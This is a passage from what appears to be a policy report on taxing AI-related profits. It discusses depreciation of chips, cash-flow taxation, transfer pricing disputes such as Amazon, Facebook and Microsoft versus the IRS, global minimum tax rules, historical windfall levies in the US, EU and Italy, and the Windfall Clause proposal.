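| Electricity, staff and repairs | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Depreciation of buildings, power and cooling | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Depreciation of chips | −2.0 | −1.0 |
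| Yearly profit | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The longer chip life makes the profit six times as large and determines whether the data center earns any rent. If its investors need 8%, the normal return in the first year is $0.8 billion. With six-year chips, the profit exceeds that return by $0.4 billion, which is rent, but with three-year chips it falls $0.6 billion short.

These errors are eventually corrected in the owner's accounts, but a levy based on them may not be. If the owner assumes the chips will last six years and they turn out to be worthless after three, it has to write off the remaining $3 billion. Its true profit over the three years was $0.6 billion, so a 25% levy should have come to $150 million. The owner would already have paid $900 million, and it wouldn't get the difference back unless the law allowed refunds.

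Both examples assume that a chip loses the same amount of value every year. *Mind The GAAP Again* (DSHR, 2026) argues that this method doesn't match how AI hardware earns money. If the chips in the data center instead lose 40% of their remaining value each year, depreciation in the first year is $2.4 billion and the data center loses $0.2 billion that year.

The computing shortage of 2026 suggests that older chips may hold their value better than that. In one quarter, Anthropic paid for $5 billion of short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. When capacity is that scarce, a four-year-old chip can still be worth using. A surplus would quickly reverse this, and nobody setting a depreciation schedule today knows whether the shortage will last.

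A levy would give companies a reason to choose the shorter life, which would cut the measured profit from $1.2 billion to $0.2 billion. Tax law usually prevents this by setting the depreciation schedule itself, though that doesn't make the measured profit any more accurate. Before special deductions, the US schedule for computers is five years, even if a company reports a different life to its investors.

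This question mostly doesn't arise under current US law, because companies can deduct the cost of equipment in the year they start using it. If the buildings, power and cooling stay on the slower schedule, the data center would have a taxable loss of $3.8 billion in its first year and a taxable profit of $2.2 billion in each later year. A company can use the first-year loss to reduce the tax on profit from its other businesses, and it can keep doing this for a long time if it opens a larger data center every year.

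### Taxing cash flow instead

Immediate deduction is one part of a cash-flow tax, which economists have long recommended for taxing rent without measuring depreciation. In the simplest version, a company pays tax on the cash it receives from customers minus what it spends on wages, purchases and new equipment, and it can't deduct interest. If it spends more than it receives, the government pays it the tax rate times the difference.

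Suppose the tax rate is 25%, and a company spends $100 million on chips that earn money for one year. The government pays the company $25 million. If the company needs a 10% return and the chips bring in $110 million, the company pays $27.5 million in tax, which only gives the government back its $25 million plus a 10% return. If the chips bring in $150 million, the company pays $37.5 million. The extra $10 million is a quarter of the $40 million of rent.

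The government has taxed the rent without knowing the required return, how long the chips last or what they are worth. The tax also handles risk well. With the ten AI labs, the government would pay out $2.5 billion at the start and collect $2.75 billion from the successful one, so investors who earned only a normal return would lose nothing to the tax.

US law differs from this in two ways. First, companies can still deduct interest, subject to limits. If a company borrows the $100 million at 10%, it deducts the cost of the chips and then $10 million of interest. At a 25% rate, the interest deduction saves it $2.5 million in tax on an investment that earned no rent, which subsidizes data centers built with debt. Second, a company that makes a loss gets no refund. It must carry the loss forward and can usually set it against only 80% of a later year's taxable income.

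Refunds would be hard to justify to voters. If OpenAI's cash flow in 2025 had been about the same as its operating loss, a 25% cash-flow tax would have required the government to pay OpenAI more than $5 billion. A government could instead let companies carry losses forward with interest, but then it would have to choose an interest rate, which raises some of the same disagreements as choosing a required return. The timing is also a problem for anyone who wants to pay a dividend soon, because a company that invests more than it earns would owe nothing for years, even if it eventually paid a great deal.

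Some measurement questions also remain. Shares given to employees use no cash, so the law would have to either value the shares or ignore this pay and tax some of the workers' income as if it were rent. The simple version doesn't tax the interest a company earns, which was $2.4 billion for Anthropic in nine months. The tax also applies to rent from every source, so a government that wanted only the rent from AI would still need to separate it.

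A cash-flow tax also depends on the price set for each payment. If the data center's owner sold its computing power to a foreign subsidiary for $2 billion a year instead of $3 billion, the US tax base would fall by $1 billion a year, however long the chips lasted.

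## Where multinational groups book AI profit

When the data center's owner sells computing power to its own subsidiary, it charges a transfer price, the price one part of a corporate group charges another. Transfer prices leave the group's total profit unchanged but determine how much of it each country can tax. They can also matter within one country, as when the call center and its AI supplier belonged to the same group.

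### One model, four countries

A hypothetical group develops an AI model in the United States. Its Irish affiliate owns the model, its Norwegian affiliate runs it on servers, and its German affiliate sells it to customers for $1 billion a year. The group spends $200 million on research, $300 million on servers and $100 million on sales staff, which leaves a profit of $400 million.

The German affiliate collects the $1 billion and pays the sales staff. It pays the Norwegian affiliate $330 million for computing, which is the cost plus 10%. It also pays the Irish affiliate a royalty for the right to use the model. The Irish affiliate pays $220 million of that royalty to the US company for the research, which is also the cost plus 10%. The table shows the profit in each country, in millions of dollars, when the royalty is 30% or 50% of sales.

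| Country | What the affiliate does | Profit at a 30% royalty | Profit at a 50% royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Develops the model | 20 | 20 |
| Ireland | Owns the model | 80 | 280 |
| Norway | Runs the model | 30 | 30 |
| Germany | Sells the model | 270 | 70 |
| Total | | 400 | 400 |

The group has the same staff, servers and customers in both cases. If it pays tax at about 30% in Germany and 15% in Ireland, the higher royalty saves it $30 million a year. The higher royalty would also shrink the base of a German levy on AI profit by 74%. A US levy would apply to only $20 million either way, even though Americans built the model.

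Most countries try to limit this with the arm's-length standard, the rule that transfer prices should match what unrelated companies would have agreed to. The rule works fairly well for the Norwegian servers, because independent companies rent out similar ones, but the royalty is much harder to check.

### No comparable sale

When the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, challenged Coca-Cola's transfer prices, it compared the profits of the company's foreign affiliates with those of independent bottlers, according to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit weighs Coca-Cola, IRS clash over transfer pricing methodology change-up*. Even with this benchmark, the dispute led to years of litigation. Bloomberg Government's *Coca-Cola, IRS Battle Over Billions* (2026) reports that an appeals court was due to hear the case in June 2026, with as much as $20 billion at stake.

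A frontier model, one of the most capable available, has no equivalent of the independent bottler. AI labs sell access to their models, but the price includes computing and covers only use of the current model. They seldom sell a leading model outright or the right to build its successors. The closest deals tend to be combined with other business. Microsoft, for example, has licensed OpenAI's technology while also owning part of OpenAI and selling it computing power, so nobody can tell what the license alone would have cost. Other companies give models away. German tax officials could cite a free model as evidence that the royalty should be low, but the group could reply that customers pay for what the free model can't do.

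If there is no good comparison, officials can look at who does the work. Under guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, the return on an intangible asset should go to the affiliates that develop, maintain and exploit it, not just to the legal owner. In the example, that would move profit from Ireland to the United States. But if AI agents do most of the research, the people directing it may be a small team, and a multinational could move 30 people to Ireland much more easily than 3,000.

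Groups also need a rule for sharing the cost of AI. In its accounts for the year to June 2026, Microsoft generally divided spending on AI infrastructure and training among its business units in proportion to gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of sales. Suppose an AI unit has a gross margin of $20 billion and the rest of the company has $80 billion. The AI unit would bear $2 billion of a $10 billion training bill, so its profit would be $8 billion higher than if it bore the whole bill. Microsoft uses this split to report to investors, not to calculate tax, but a group charging its Irish affiliate for training would need a similar rule and would have no market price to check it against.

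### Buying into existing technology

US companies have often moved technology abroad through cost-sharing agreements, which the U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025) explains in detail. The parent and its foreign affiliate divide the world into territories, and each owns the results of future development in its own territory. Each company pays a share of the development costs equal to its share of the expected benefits, so an affiliate that expects 40% of the benefits pays 40% of the costs.

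The affiliate must make a separate payment, called the buy-in, to build on technology the parent already has. The parent pays tax on this payment at home, so a group that wants to keep profit in a low-tax country has a reason to set the buy-in low.

For an AI model, the right buy-in depends on what the affiliate is really buying. Suppose the model will earn the affiliate $1 billion in its first year, with future money discounted at 15% a year. A standard formula for the value today is

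value = first year's earnings / (discount rate − growth rate)

If newer models halve the model's earnings every year, the growth rate is −50% and the model is worth about $1.5 billion. If all its successors build on it and earnings grow by 5% a year forever, the same formula gives $10 billion. Engineers at the lab could probably argue for either figure. The $10 billion is too high if it includes profit from later research that the affiliate helps to pay for, but the $1.5 billion is too low if the successors depend on the original.

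### Amazon and Facebook

In 2005, Amazon moved the European rights to its website technology into a European subsidiary. Amazon valued the subsidiary's buy-in payment for those rights at about $255 million, while the IRS valued it at $3.6 billion. *Is Amazon.com Inc the Death Knell of the IRS Cost Sharing Agreement* (Kluwer Tax Blog, 2017) attributes much of the gap to different assumptions about time. Amazon assumed that the 2005 technology would lose most of its value over seven years, while the IRS counted cash flows that continued forever. About 58% of the IRS figure came from cash flows in 2012 and later.

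The IRS had also valued the European operation as a whole business rather than as three groups of assets, according to The Tax Adviser's *Amazon wins transfer pricing case*. The Tax Court rejected this in 2017 and mostly followed Amazon's approach, leaving the two sides to work out the total. An appeals court agreed in 2019, ruling that the buy-in did not have to cover things like Amazon's employees and its "culture of innovation". But *Amazon.com defeats IRS appeal in U.S. tax dispute* (Stempel, 2019) reports that the court had "no doubt" the IRS would be right under the broader definition of intangible property that Congress adopted in 2017. An AI lab moving a model abroad today would have trouble leaving out the value of its research team.

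Facebook, now Meta, gave its Irish subsidiary the rights to its technology and user relationships outside the United States and Canada in 2010. The company valued them at $6.3 billion. The IRS valued them at $13.88 billion in 2016, according to the accounting firm EY (2025), and later raised its figure to $19.945 billion.

One dispute was over how much an independent company would charge to sell Facebook's advertising abroad. The more the Irish subsidiary earned for this work, the less it owed for the technology. Facebook's expert started from the 30% commission that Facebook paid outside resellers, and reduced it to 21.3% of revenue because only 71% of the revenue came from accounts managed by staff. The IRS expert used costs plus 8%, taken from Facebook's contracts with its own affiliates. The judge found fault with both, because the resellers worked mainly in minor markets and couldn't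 use Facebook's automated sales system, and the affiliates were guaranteed a profit. She settled on costs plus 13.9%, based on advertising agencies, which she considered less flawed.

| | Amazon | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the transfer | 2005 | 2010 |
| Company's valuation | $255 million | $6.3 billion |
| Highest IRS valuation | $3.6 billion | $19.945 billion |
| IRS valuation divided by the company's | 14 | 3.2 |
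| Court's figure | No total in the ruling | $7.786 billion (estimate) |
| Years from transfer to ruling | 12, or 14 with the appeal | Nearly 15 |

The spread between valuations is a rough measure of error, though it overstates a neutral expert's uncertainty because each side hires experts to argue its case. The judge wrote that she had used "a large shaker of salt" with the experts' testimony. One of the company's experts began with a value of $8.619 billion and ended 31% lower, at $5.915 billion.

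The disagreement shrank to about 6% once the judge had chosen the method and the main inputs. The company then calculated $7.79 billion and the IRS $8.24 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook, IRS Remain at Loggerheads in Transfer Pricing Dispute* (2025). A law that fixed the inputs in advance could therefore make the amount much easier to predict, but not necessarily more accurate. For example, using the judge's discount rate of 17.7% instead of 15% for the AI model with growing earnings would reduce its value from $10 billion to $7.9 billion.

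### Correcting the price afterwards

Curtis, Avi-Yonah and Chamberlain (2025), in *Facebook Decision Enables IRS to Seek CWI Enforcement Against Meta*, count this as the third case, after those of Amazon and the software company Veritas, in which a company defeated most or all of a very large IRS increase. They suspect that Meta's victory may prove expensive, because the ruling leaves the IRS free to use a different rule, which lets it reprice a transfer later if the affiliate earns far more than the original price implied. The usual trigger is a return worth more than one and a half times what the affiliate invested, both in present value.

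The IRS used the rule a few months after the decision. TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025) reports that the IRS demanded $15.95 billion in tax and penalties from Meta for 2017 to 2019, largely because of the same 2010 transfer. The original case was over a bill of $1.73 million for 2010, although the IRS position could have cost Meta up to $9 billion if applied to later years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court*. The $15.95 billion doesn't account for the reductions in other US taxes that would follow if Meta lost.

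Meta calls the demand a "do-over", as Law360's *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case* reports, and argues that it breaks the arm's-length standard. The argument has some force, since an unrelated company that paid a fixed price for the technology in 2010 would not have to pay more in 2017. But unrelated companies selling something this uncertain might well have agreed to share later gains. Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill* reports that the IRS has asked the Tax Court to uphold the rule.

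Setting a levy on AI profit in hindsight would let officials use what a new model actually earned, which nobody can predict. But neither the company nor the people receiving a dividend would know the amount for years.

Microsoft's dispute with the IRS shows how long this can take. In September 2023 the IRS proposed an extra $28.9 billion in tax, plus penalties and interest, for 2004 to 2013, mainly over transfer prices. In mid-2026 Microsoft was still contesting this through the IRS's appeals office, and the case had not reached court 22 years after the first of those tax years. The IRS was also still auditing Microsoft for 2014 to 2017.

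Microsoft made $165.9 billion before tax in the year to June 2026 and booked 38% of that outside the United States. Its regional center in Ireland accounted for 81% of the foreign part, or about $50 billion. Meta, which also sells worldwide, booked only 7% of its 2025 profit abroad. A US levy on domestic profit would cover nearly all of Meta's profit but less than two thirds of Microsoft's. The difference partly reflects choices about which affiliate owns which assets, and may also reflect where the two companies do their work.

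### How much profit moves

Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated the worldwide total in *The Missing Profits of Nations*. They compared foreign-owned companies in tax havens with local companies there. In Ireland, foreign-owned companies reported about $8 of profit for every $1 they paid in wages, far more than local companies did. The economists treated the excess as profit that belonged elsewhere:

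shifted profit = (foreign companies' profit per dollar of wages − local companies' profit per dollar of wages) × foreign companies' wages

Suppose the foreign companies in a haven pay $10 billion in wages and report $80 billion of profit, while local companies earn 50 cents of profit per dollar of wages. At the local rate, the foreign companies would have earned $5 billion, so the formula counts the other $75 billion as shifted. Adding up the havens, the economists found that multinationals shifted more than $600 billion in 2015, or 36% of the profit they made outside their home countries. That was about 5% of all corporate profit in the world. Windfall Trust misreads the estimate as around 40% of global corporate profits.

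Critics object that the method counts the entire gap as profit shifting, although a foreign drug factory in Ireland may really be more productive than a local shop. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson found that some estimates, mainly those that use US surveys, can also count the same profit twice when one affiliate owns another. Correcting this reduced one estimate of lost US revenue from at least 30% of corporate tax receipts to less than 10%.

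AI will make the wage comparison less reliable. A highly automated company earns a lot of profit per dollar of wages wherever it operates. If an AI company ran a real data center in Ireland with 50 technicians, the formula would treat most of the profit as shifted, including the normal return on the chips.

Fatih Guvenen, Raymond Mataloni, Dylan Rassier and Kim Ruhl used a different method to measure the effect on US statistics. They divided each US multinational's worldwide profit among countries according to where the group paid its staff and made its sales. They estimated that about 38% of the income that official figures credited to foreign affiliates belonged in the United States. In an earlier version of the study, the correction added 0.1 percentage points a year to US productivity growth from 1994 to 2004, and 0.25 points a year from 2004 to 2008.

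Reassigning this profit to the US also lowers the US labor share, because measured output rises and wages don't. A dividend that starts when the labor share falls below 50% could therefore start late if AI companies book more of their profit abroad. The result depends on assuming that profit belongs where the staff and customers are, a reasonable convention that the data can't confirm.

### Dividing the group's total profit

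Governments could apply the same idea to tax through formula apportionment, which divides a group's worldwide profit among places using a formula based on sales, staff or assets. US states already divide profit made within the country this way. Transfer prices stop mattering because the calculation starts from the group's total profit.

If the formula used only sales, Germany could tax the invented group's whole $400 million. Suppose instead that sales, pay and physical assets each count for a third. The American staff receive 60% of the group's pay, the German staff 36% and the Norwegian staff 4%, while 90% of the physical assets are in Norway and 10% in the United States. Germany could then tax $181 million of the profit, Norway $125 million, the United States $93 million and Ireland nothing. Raising the royalty from 30% to 50% would not change these amounts.

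The group would look for other things to move. Putting the servers in Ireland instead of Norway would shift $120 million of taxable profit to Ireland. Moving servers is far more expensive than rewriting a license, but a growing AI company keeps building new data centers and can choose where the next one goes. A formula that counts pay would also assign less profit to any country where AI replaces staff.

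Customers are harder to move, which favors a formula based on sales. A group might still shift its sales by selling to an independent reseller in a low-tax country, which would then sell to German customers. The law could instead count sales by the final user's location, but that user is hard to find when a German bank uses an AI model through another company's software and an Irish cloud account. Formula apportionment also leaves room to dispute the group's total profit, including how quickly chips lose value and when to deduct training costs, and it divides all of that profit, not just the part that AI caused.

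The OECD's "Amount A" would have let countries tax part of the largest groups' profit, using a formula based on where the customers were. It covered groups with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%, and applied to 25% of the profit above that margin. A group with €40 billion of revenue and €14 billion of profit has €10 billion of profit above the 10% margin, so the customers' countries could have taxed €2.5 billion. A country with a tenth of the sales could have taxed €250 million of that.

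Coca-Cola and the IRS once agreed on a similar formula. Affiliates that made the drink's concentrate kept a 10% margin on sales and split the remaining profit equally with the parent company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola’s $18B Tax Case?*. Such a formula avoids arguments over comparisons as long as both sides keep to it, but the IRS later abandoned this one.

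Amount A would have made royalties paid between companies in the same group much less useful for avoiding tax in the customers' countries. Companies near the thresholds would probably have tried to report a margin below 10% or to split off a business to bring revenue under €20 billion. AI labs with operating losses, such as Anthropic, would have owed nothing, however large their revenue.

The treaty for Amount A could take effect only if at least 30 countries joined and together hosted 60% of the affected groups, under a points system. The United States was home to so many of these groups that the treaty could not take effect without it. Countries missed a June 2024 target for signing, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the wider OECD tax deal had no force in the United States.

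### A minimum rate

The global minimum tax, the other half of that deal, requires a group with revenue of at least €750 million to pay a top-up tax in any country where it pays less than 15%, to bring its rate up to 15%. It doesn't reallocate profit among countries. It makes zero-tax havens much less attractive, but groups can still gain by shifting profit from a country that taxes it at 30% to one that taxes it at 15%. The invented group would still save $30 million by raising its royalty.

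The tax also exempts annual profit equal to a small share of payroll and of the value of physical assets, eventually 5% of each. A company with a $10 billion data center in a low-tax country would therefore have up to $500 million more profit exempted each year, which gives companies another reason to move servers instead of patents.

In January 2026 the countries in the deal agreed to exempt US-based groups from its main international rules. These groups still owe the top-up taxes that countries such as Ireland charge on profit booked within their borders. The United States also has a minimum tax of roughly 14% on foreign profit, but it applies to a group's average tax rate across countries. Suppose a US group makes $100 million in a country with no tax and $100 million in a country that taxes it at 28%. Its average rate is 14%, so it owes nothing more under the US rule. The global rule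 applies to each country separately and would add $15 million in tax on the profit from the first country.

Windfall Trust would make the minimum tax the top bracket of a progressive corporate tax. Very profitable multinationals would face a high worldwide rate, perhaps 25%, while each country set its own lower rates for smaller companies. The proposal would also raise the share of profit that Amount A moves to customers' countries from 25% to as much as 50%. Unlike a progressive tax that only one country adopts, a worldwide top rate would reduce the gain from moving profit to a low-tax country.

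Windfall Trust roughly estimates that a 25% minimum tax would raise at least $400 billion a year, compared with the OECD's estimate of $155–190 billion for a 15% minimum. Revenue can rise faster than the rate because a higher minimum also applies to profit in countries that already charge 15% or more. The EU Tax Observatory found that raising the European Union's minimum from 15% to 21% would increase its revenue from about €80 billion a year to nearly €170 billion. None of these figures measures profit from AI.

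The proposal's main weakness is that its brackets depend on the amount of profit, though it is justified partly by the claim that AI companies will earn large economic rents. A company that earns $100 billion on $1 trillion of capital has a 10% return, which may be no more than its investors require. A company that earns $1 billion on $2 billion of capital probably has much more rent for its size but would pay a lower rate. Windfall Trust accepts that the largest companies would try to split up. If the tax applied to the whole group, creating more subsidiaries wouldn't reduce it, so these companies would have to separate their ownership, for example by giving shareholders stock in a new AI company.

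Windfall Trust presents the plan as a long-term strategy and admits that tax experts will doubt it. The 2026 exemption is the most immediate obstacle. Many of the largest AI companies are American, so a top rate built on the current rules would miss much of the profit it was meant to tax.

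## Windfall formulas and the choice of baseline

A windfall levy charges a company on its profit above a baseline, which is the level of profit that the law treats as ordinary. Nobody has to work out whether AI, a war or good management produced the extra profit. The basic formula is

levy = t × max(0, P − B)

where P is the company's profit for the year, B is the baseline and *t* is the rate. A company with profit below the baseline owes nothing and gets no refund.

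The formula still relies on a counterfactual, because its baseline is a proxy for what the company would have earned in ordinary times. At a 33% rate, a baseline that is $1 billion too low makes the company pay $330 million too much.

### Three kinds of baseline

A hypothetical chip designer earned an average of $5 billion a year over the past four years. AI then raised demand for its chips, and this year it earned $15 billion. Its shareholders have $50 billion invested in it. The table shows what it would owe at a 33% rate, in billions of dollars, assuming world output (W) is roughly $125 trillion.

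| Baseline | Formula | B | Profit above B | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own past average, plus 20% | 1.2 × average past profit | 6 | 9 | 2.97 |
| A fixed return on invested capital (K) | 0.08 × K | 4 | 11 | 3.63 |
| A fixed sum | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1.65 |
| A share of world output | 0.001 × W | 125 | 0 | 0 |

Like Bayraktar's pre-adoption benchmark, a baseline from the company's own past counts every later change in profit as windfall, including profit from a rival the company has since bought. It also protects old monopoly profits from redistribution, because they raise the baseline.

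Profit above a baseline return on capital is closer to economic rent, but officials must choose the 8% rate and decide what counts as capital. Companies can also reduce the levy by adding capital. Another $1 billion of equipment would raise the chip designer's baseline by $80 million and cut its levy by about $26 million a year.

Using a fixed sum as the baseline requires neither past accounts nor a valuation of capital, but like Windfall Trust's brackets, it does not adjust for a company's rate of return.

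### The American choice of credits

During the Second World War, the United States let each company choose between two baselines, which the law called credits. The earnings credit was 95% of the company's average profit from 1936 to 1939. The invested-capital credit started at 8% of invested capital, and Congress later reduced the percentage for larger companies. The chip designer's credit would be $4.75 billion based on earnings or $4 billion based on capital at 8%, so it would choose earnings.

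The choice helped companies such as railroads, which had a lot of capital but had done badly in the 1930s. It also cost the government money, since each company used whichever credit left less profit to tax. Even so, companies owed about $11 billion for 1943, more than twice what they owed in ordinary corporate income tax.

Much of that came from very high rates, which reached 95%. At that rate, an extra dollar of advertising cost a company only about 15 cents, counting the tenth of the tax that the government promised to return after the war. Managers then have little reason to control costs, and wasteful spending lowers measured profit as effectively as manipulating the accounts.

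Neither credit suited every company. Some had suffered a strike or a flood in the late 1930s, and others had only just started. Congress let these companies apply for a "constructive" baseline, an estimate of what they would normally have earned. A baseline is meant to avoid the need for such estimates. Officials and courts were still dealing with the applications years after the war.

### Europe's energy contribution

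In October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices, the European Union adopted a temporary levy on oil, gas, coal and refining companies. According to the European Commission's *Report on Chapter III of Council Regulation (EU) No 2022/1854* (2025), companies owed at least 33% of any taxable profit above 120% of their 2018–2021 average, for 2022, 2023 or both. Member countries could set a higher rate or adopt their own equivalent measure.

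The levy covered only companies that earned at least 75% of their turnover from listed activities such as extraction and refining. Officials therefore didn't have to split a company's profit between oil and everything else, but a company that earned 70% of its turnover from those activities owed nothing. A similar test for AI would cover Anthropic and probably exclude Microsoft.

Governments had collected €26.15 billion by the end of June 2024, slightly more than the original estimate of €25 billion. About €10.4 billion of this came from the eight countries that used their own measures, including €6.3 billion from Italy, so the total does not show how well the EU formula worked. Receipts also varied widely among the countries that used the EU levy. The Netherlands collected €5.6 billion, while Germany had collected €113 million for 2022 and nothing yet of the €1 billion it expected for 2023.

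Companies challenged the levy in several countries, and the EU's top court had not ruled by early December 2026. PwC's *Stay of execution of EU energy crisis contribution* explains that, under the test Germany's highest tax court applies in the meantime, national courts can suspend the levy only if they have serious doubts about the EU regulation's validity.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos* (2026) summarizes an October opinion by Athanasios Rantos, one of the court's independent advisers. Rantos considers the levy lawful, largely because it was exceptional and temporary. He also accepts national rules that ignored a company's earlier losses, as long as the company could still set those losses against its ordinary taxes. Ireland, for example, ignored earlier losses and charged 75%, according to its parliamentary record, Oireachtas (2023). The judges don't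 have to follow the opinion, but if they do, a permanent levy on AI profit would need a different justification, since AI is unlikely to be a two-year emergency.

A study covered by Euronews' *EU windfall tax on fossil fuel profits legally feasible, study finds* (2026) suggests that the EU could adopt a new levy on oil and gas profits without every government's consent if it designed the levy around climate or energy policy instead of revenue. This route would be awkward for supporters of an AI dividend, because their levy is meant to raise money.

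### Italy's three attempts

Italy had acted before the EU, in March 2022, and based its first levy on invoices rather than profit. Companies already report these invoices for value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production. The calculation started from the difference between a company's sales invoices and its purchase invoices (EY, 2022). In its final form, the levy took 25% of the increase in that difference from the winter of 2020–21 to the winter of 2021–22. Companies owed nothing if the increase was below 10%.

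VAT records are hard to falsify because one company's sale is another's purchase, but they leave out many of the costs that determine profit. Suppose a gas trader's sales exceeded its purchases by €100 million in the first winter and €300 million in the second, so it owed €50 million under the levy. If it also lost €150 million on contracts meant to protect it from price changes, the levy took its entire gain of €50 million.

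Energy companies made this argument in court. The Italian Constitutional Court's *Judgment No 111 Year 2024* (2024) also records their complaint that the comparison period was abnormal because the pandemic had cut sales in the first winter. The government had expected €10–11 billion from the levy, and the decree counted on almost €4 billion of that to fund emergency measures. Fonte (2022) reports that thousands of companies had refused to pay and that the government had received about €2.76 billion by the end of November. The European Commission puts the final amount for 2022 at €2.9 billion.

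In 2024 the Italian Constitutional Court upheld the levy but removed excise duties from its base. Fuel prices include these duties, which companies collect and pass on to the state, but the levy had counted them as company gains. The court found it otherwise legitimate to use increased turnover to judge a company's ability to pay (Italian Constitutional Court, *Excise duties must not be included in the taxable base*, 2024). The ruling let companies ask for partial refunds (Fonte, *Italy's constitutional court unravels Draghi's energy windfall tax*).

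The court upheld the levy again in 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Energy companies, the Consulta 'saves' the tax on extra-profits* (2025). It acknowledged that a levy without a ceiling might take a company's whole income, and accepted this only because of the extraordinary conditions of 2022. It also had to decide how to treat new companies. A company that began trading in January 2021 had no earlier months to use, so it could compare only January to April.

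For 2023, Italy replaced the VAT calculation with one close to the EU formula. According to Fonte, the tax took 50% of any 2022 income above 110% of the 2018–2021 average. The government expected about €2.6 billion from around 7,000 companies, according to Hart Energy, and collected slightly more by the following summer.

The third attempt targeted banks, which had profited from a sharp rise in interest rates. In August 2023, the government announced a 40% tax on the increase in their net interest income (interest received minus interest paid). Bank shares fell sharply, and the government soon capped the tax. The final law also let a bank avoid the tax by adding two and a half times what it owed to reserves that it couldn't pay out to shareholders. Nearly every bank did this, including Intesa Sanpaolo, the country's largest, which put about €2.1 billion into reserves instead of paying around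 €830 million in tax.

| Levy | Baseline | Expected | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU levy and national equivalents, 2022–2023 | Mostly 120% of 2018–2021 average profit | €25 billion | €26.15 billion by June 2024 |
| Italy, energy, 2022 | VAT balance of the previous winter | €10–11 billion | €2.9 billion |
| Italy, energy, 2023 | 110% of 2018–2021 average income | €2.6 billion | €3.4 billion by June 2024 |
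| Italy, banks, 2023 | 110% of 2021 net interest income | Under €3 billion | Almost nothing |

Italy's two energy levies covered much the same industry, and the one based on profit raised far more relative to its forecast. That forecast was also much lower, and officials made it after seeing the first levy fall short, so the profit base doesn't explain all of the improvement. Officials could measure banks' extra interest income quite easily, but the bank tax failed because the law offered banks an option that left the money with their shareholders.

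### The Windfall Clause

A company could also promise in advance to share extreme profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profit if it ever reaches a substantial share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The paper gives an illustrative schedule rather than a final proposal. The last column applies that schedule to world output of $125 trillion.

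| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on that slice | Slice today |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $125 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $125 billion to $1.25 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.25 trillion to $12.5 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12.5 trillion |

Profit here means the whole group's profit before income tax. The report's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. It owes about $488 billion in total ($24 billion plus $464 billion), just under 10% of its profit.

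Setting the threshold as a share of world output keeps it meaningful if AI makes the whole economy grow faster. The schedule applies whether or not the profit came from AI. In 2020 the only company with profit above 0.1% of world output was Saudi Aramco, an oil producer.

Nvidia has since passed that level. Its net income for the latest quarter was $65.3 billion, Xinhua reported in November 2026. At that rate, it would earn $261 billion a year, about 0.2% of world output. Under the schedule, Nvidia would owe about $1.4 billion, or roughly half a percent of its profit, and slightly more if profit were measured before tax. Microsoft, with $165.9 billion in profit before tax, would owe about $400 million.

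The 20% rate starts at $1.25 trillion, nearly five times Nvidia's annualized profit and more than twice its annualized revenue. If Nvidia's profit doubled every year, it would reach that threshold in less than three years, but few companies of any size sustain such growth. Anthropic is much further away and would owe nothing even if all of its annualized third-quarter revenue were profit.

A clause that takes effect this late is insurance against an extreme outcome, as O'Keefe and colleagues describe it. It would be a poor way to fund a dividend in the 2020s. Lower thresholds would bring in money sooner but make companies less willing to sign.

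### Ways around the clause

The obvious way for a company to avoid paying is to move profit to another company in the same group. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by counting the profit of the parent and all its subsidiaries, wherever they are, so the hypothetical group's Irish royalty would not reduce the total. The contract could also cover other affiliates.

A company can reduce what it owes under a windfall formula with rising rates by splitting into independent companies. A company that earned 2% of world output today, or $2.5 trillion, would owe about $261 billion. If it gave its shareholders stock in two separate companies, each earning half as much, each would owe $11 billion. The total would fall by 91%, though the same people would own the same assets. A contract could treat the new companies as one, but this would become harder to justify as their shareholders and businesses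 diverged.

A company could also sell its most valuable AI to a buyer that hadn't signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the AI was worth. This holds if both sides know what it is worth. If a company sells a promising model for $100 billion, before anyone knows that it will earn trillions, the price is below the lowest threshold and the company owes nothing under the clause. Amazon and Facebook were each involved in similar disputes over what technology was worth when it was transferred.

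Cutting prices is harder to call avoidance. If an AI company halves its prices, the public may gain more than it would from a donation. But if the main customer is a separate company with the same shareholders, the lower price only moves the windfall to a company the contract does not cover. An auditor would then need to know what an unrelated customer would have paid.

### The cost of signing

Investors may pay less for a company that has promised to give away part of its profits if it does extremely well. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the expected cost of the promise is small today. They suppose a 1% chance that the company will owe $488 billion every year from 2060, and value this at about $650 million today. Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1 for each year instead, which is the usual way to discount at 10%, gives about $1.1 billion.

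That estimate depends heavily on how likely and how distant investors think the windfall is. If they expected a 20% chance of the same payments starting in ten years, the cost would be around $410 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize that companies will become less willing to sign as their prospects improve, and the leading AI companies' prospects have improved a great deal since 2020.

They also suggest letting companies raise money by selling new shares whose claim ranks ahead of the donation. But ranking first mostly helps when a company can't pay everyone with a claim, and the clause applies only when a company is extremely profitable, so new investors would instead need an exemption from the donation. A young company could then sell so many exempt shares, and pay its staff in so many more, that the clause would eventually cover only a small part of its profit.

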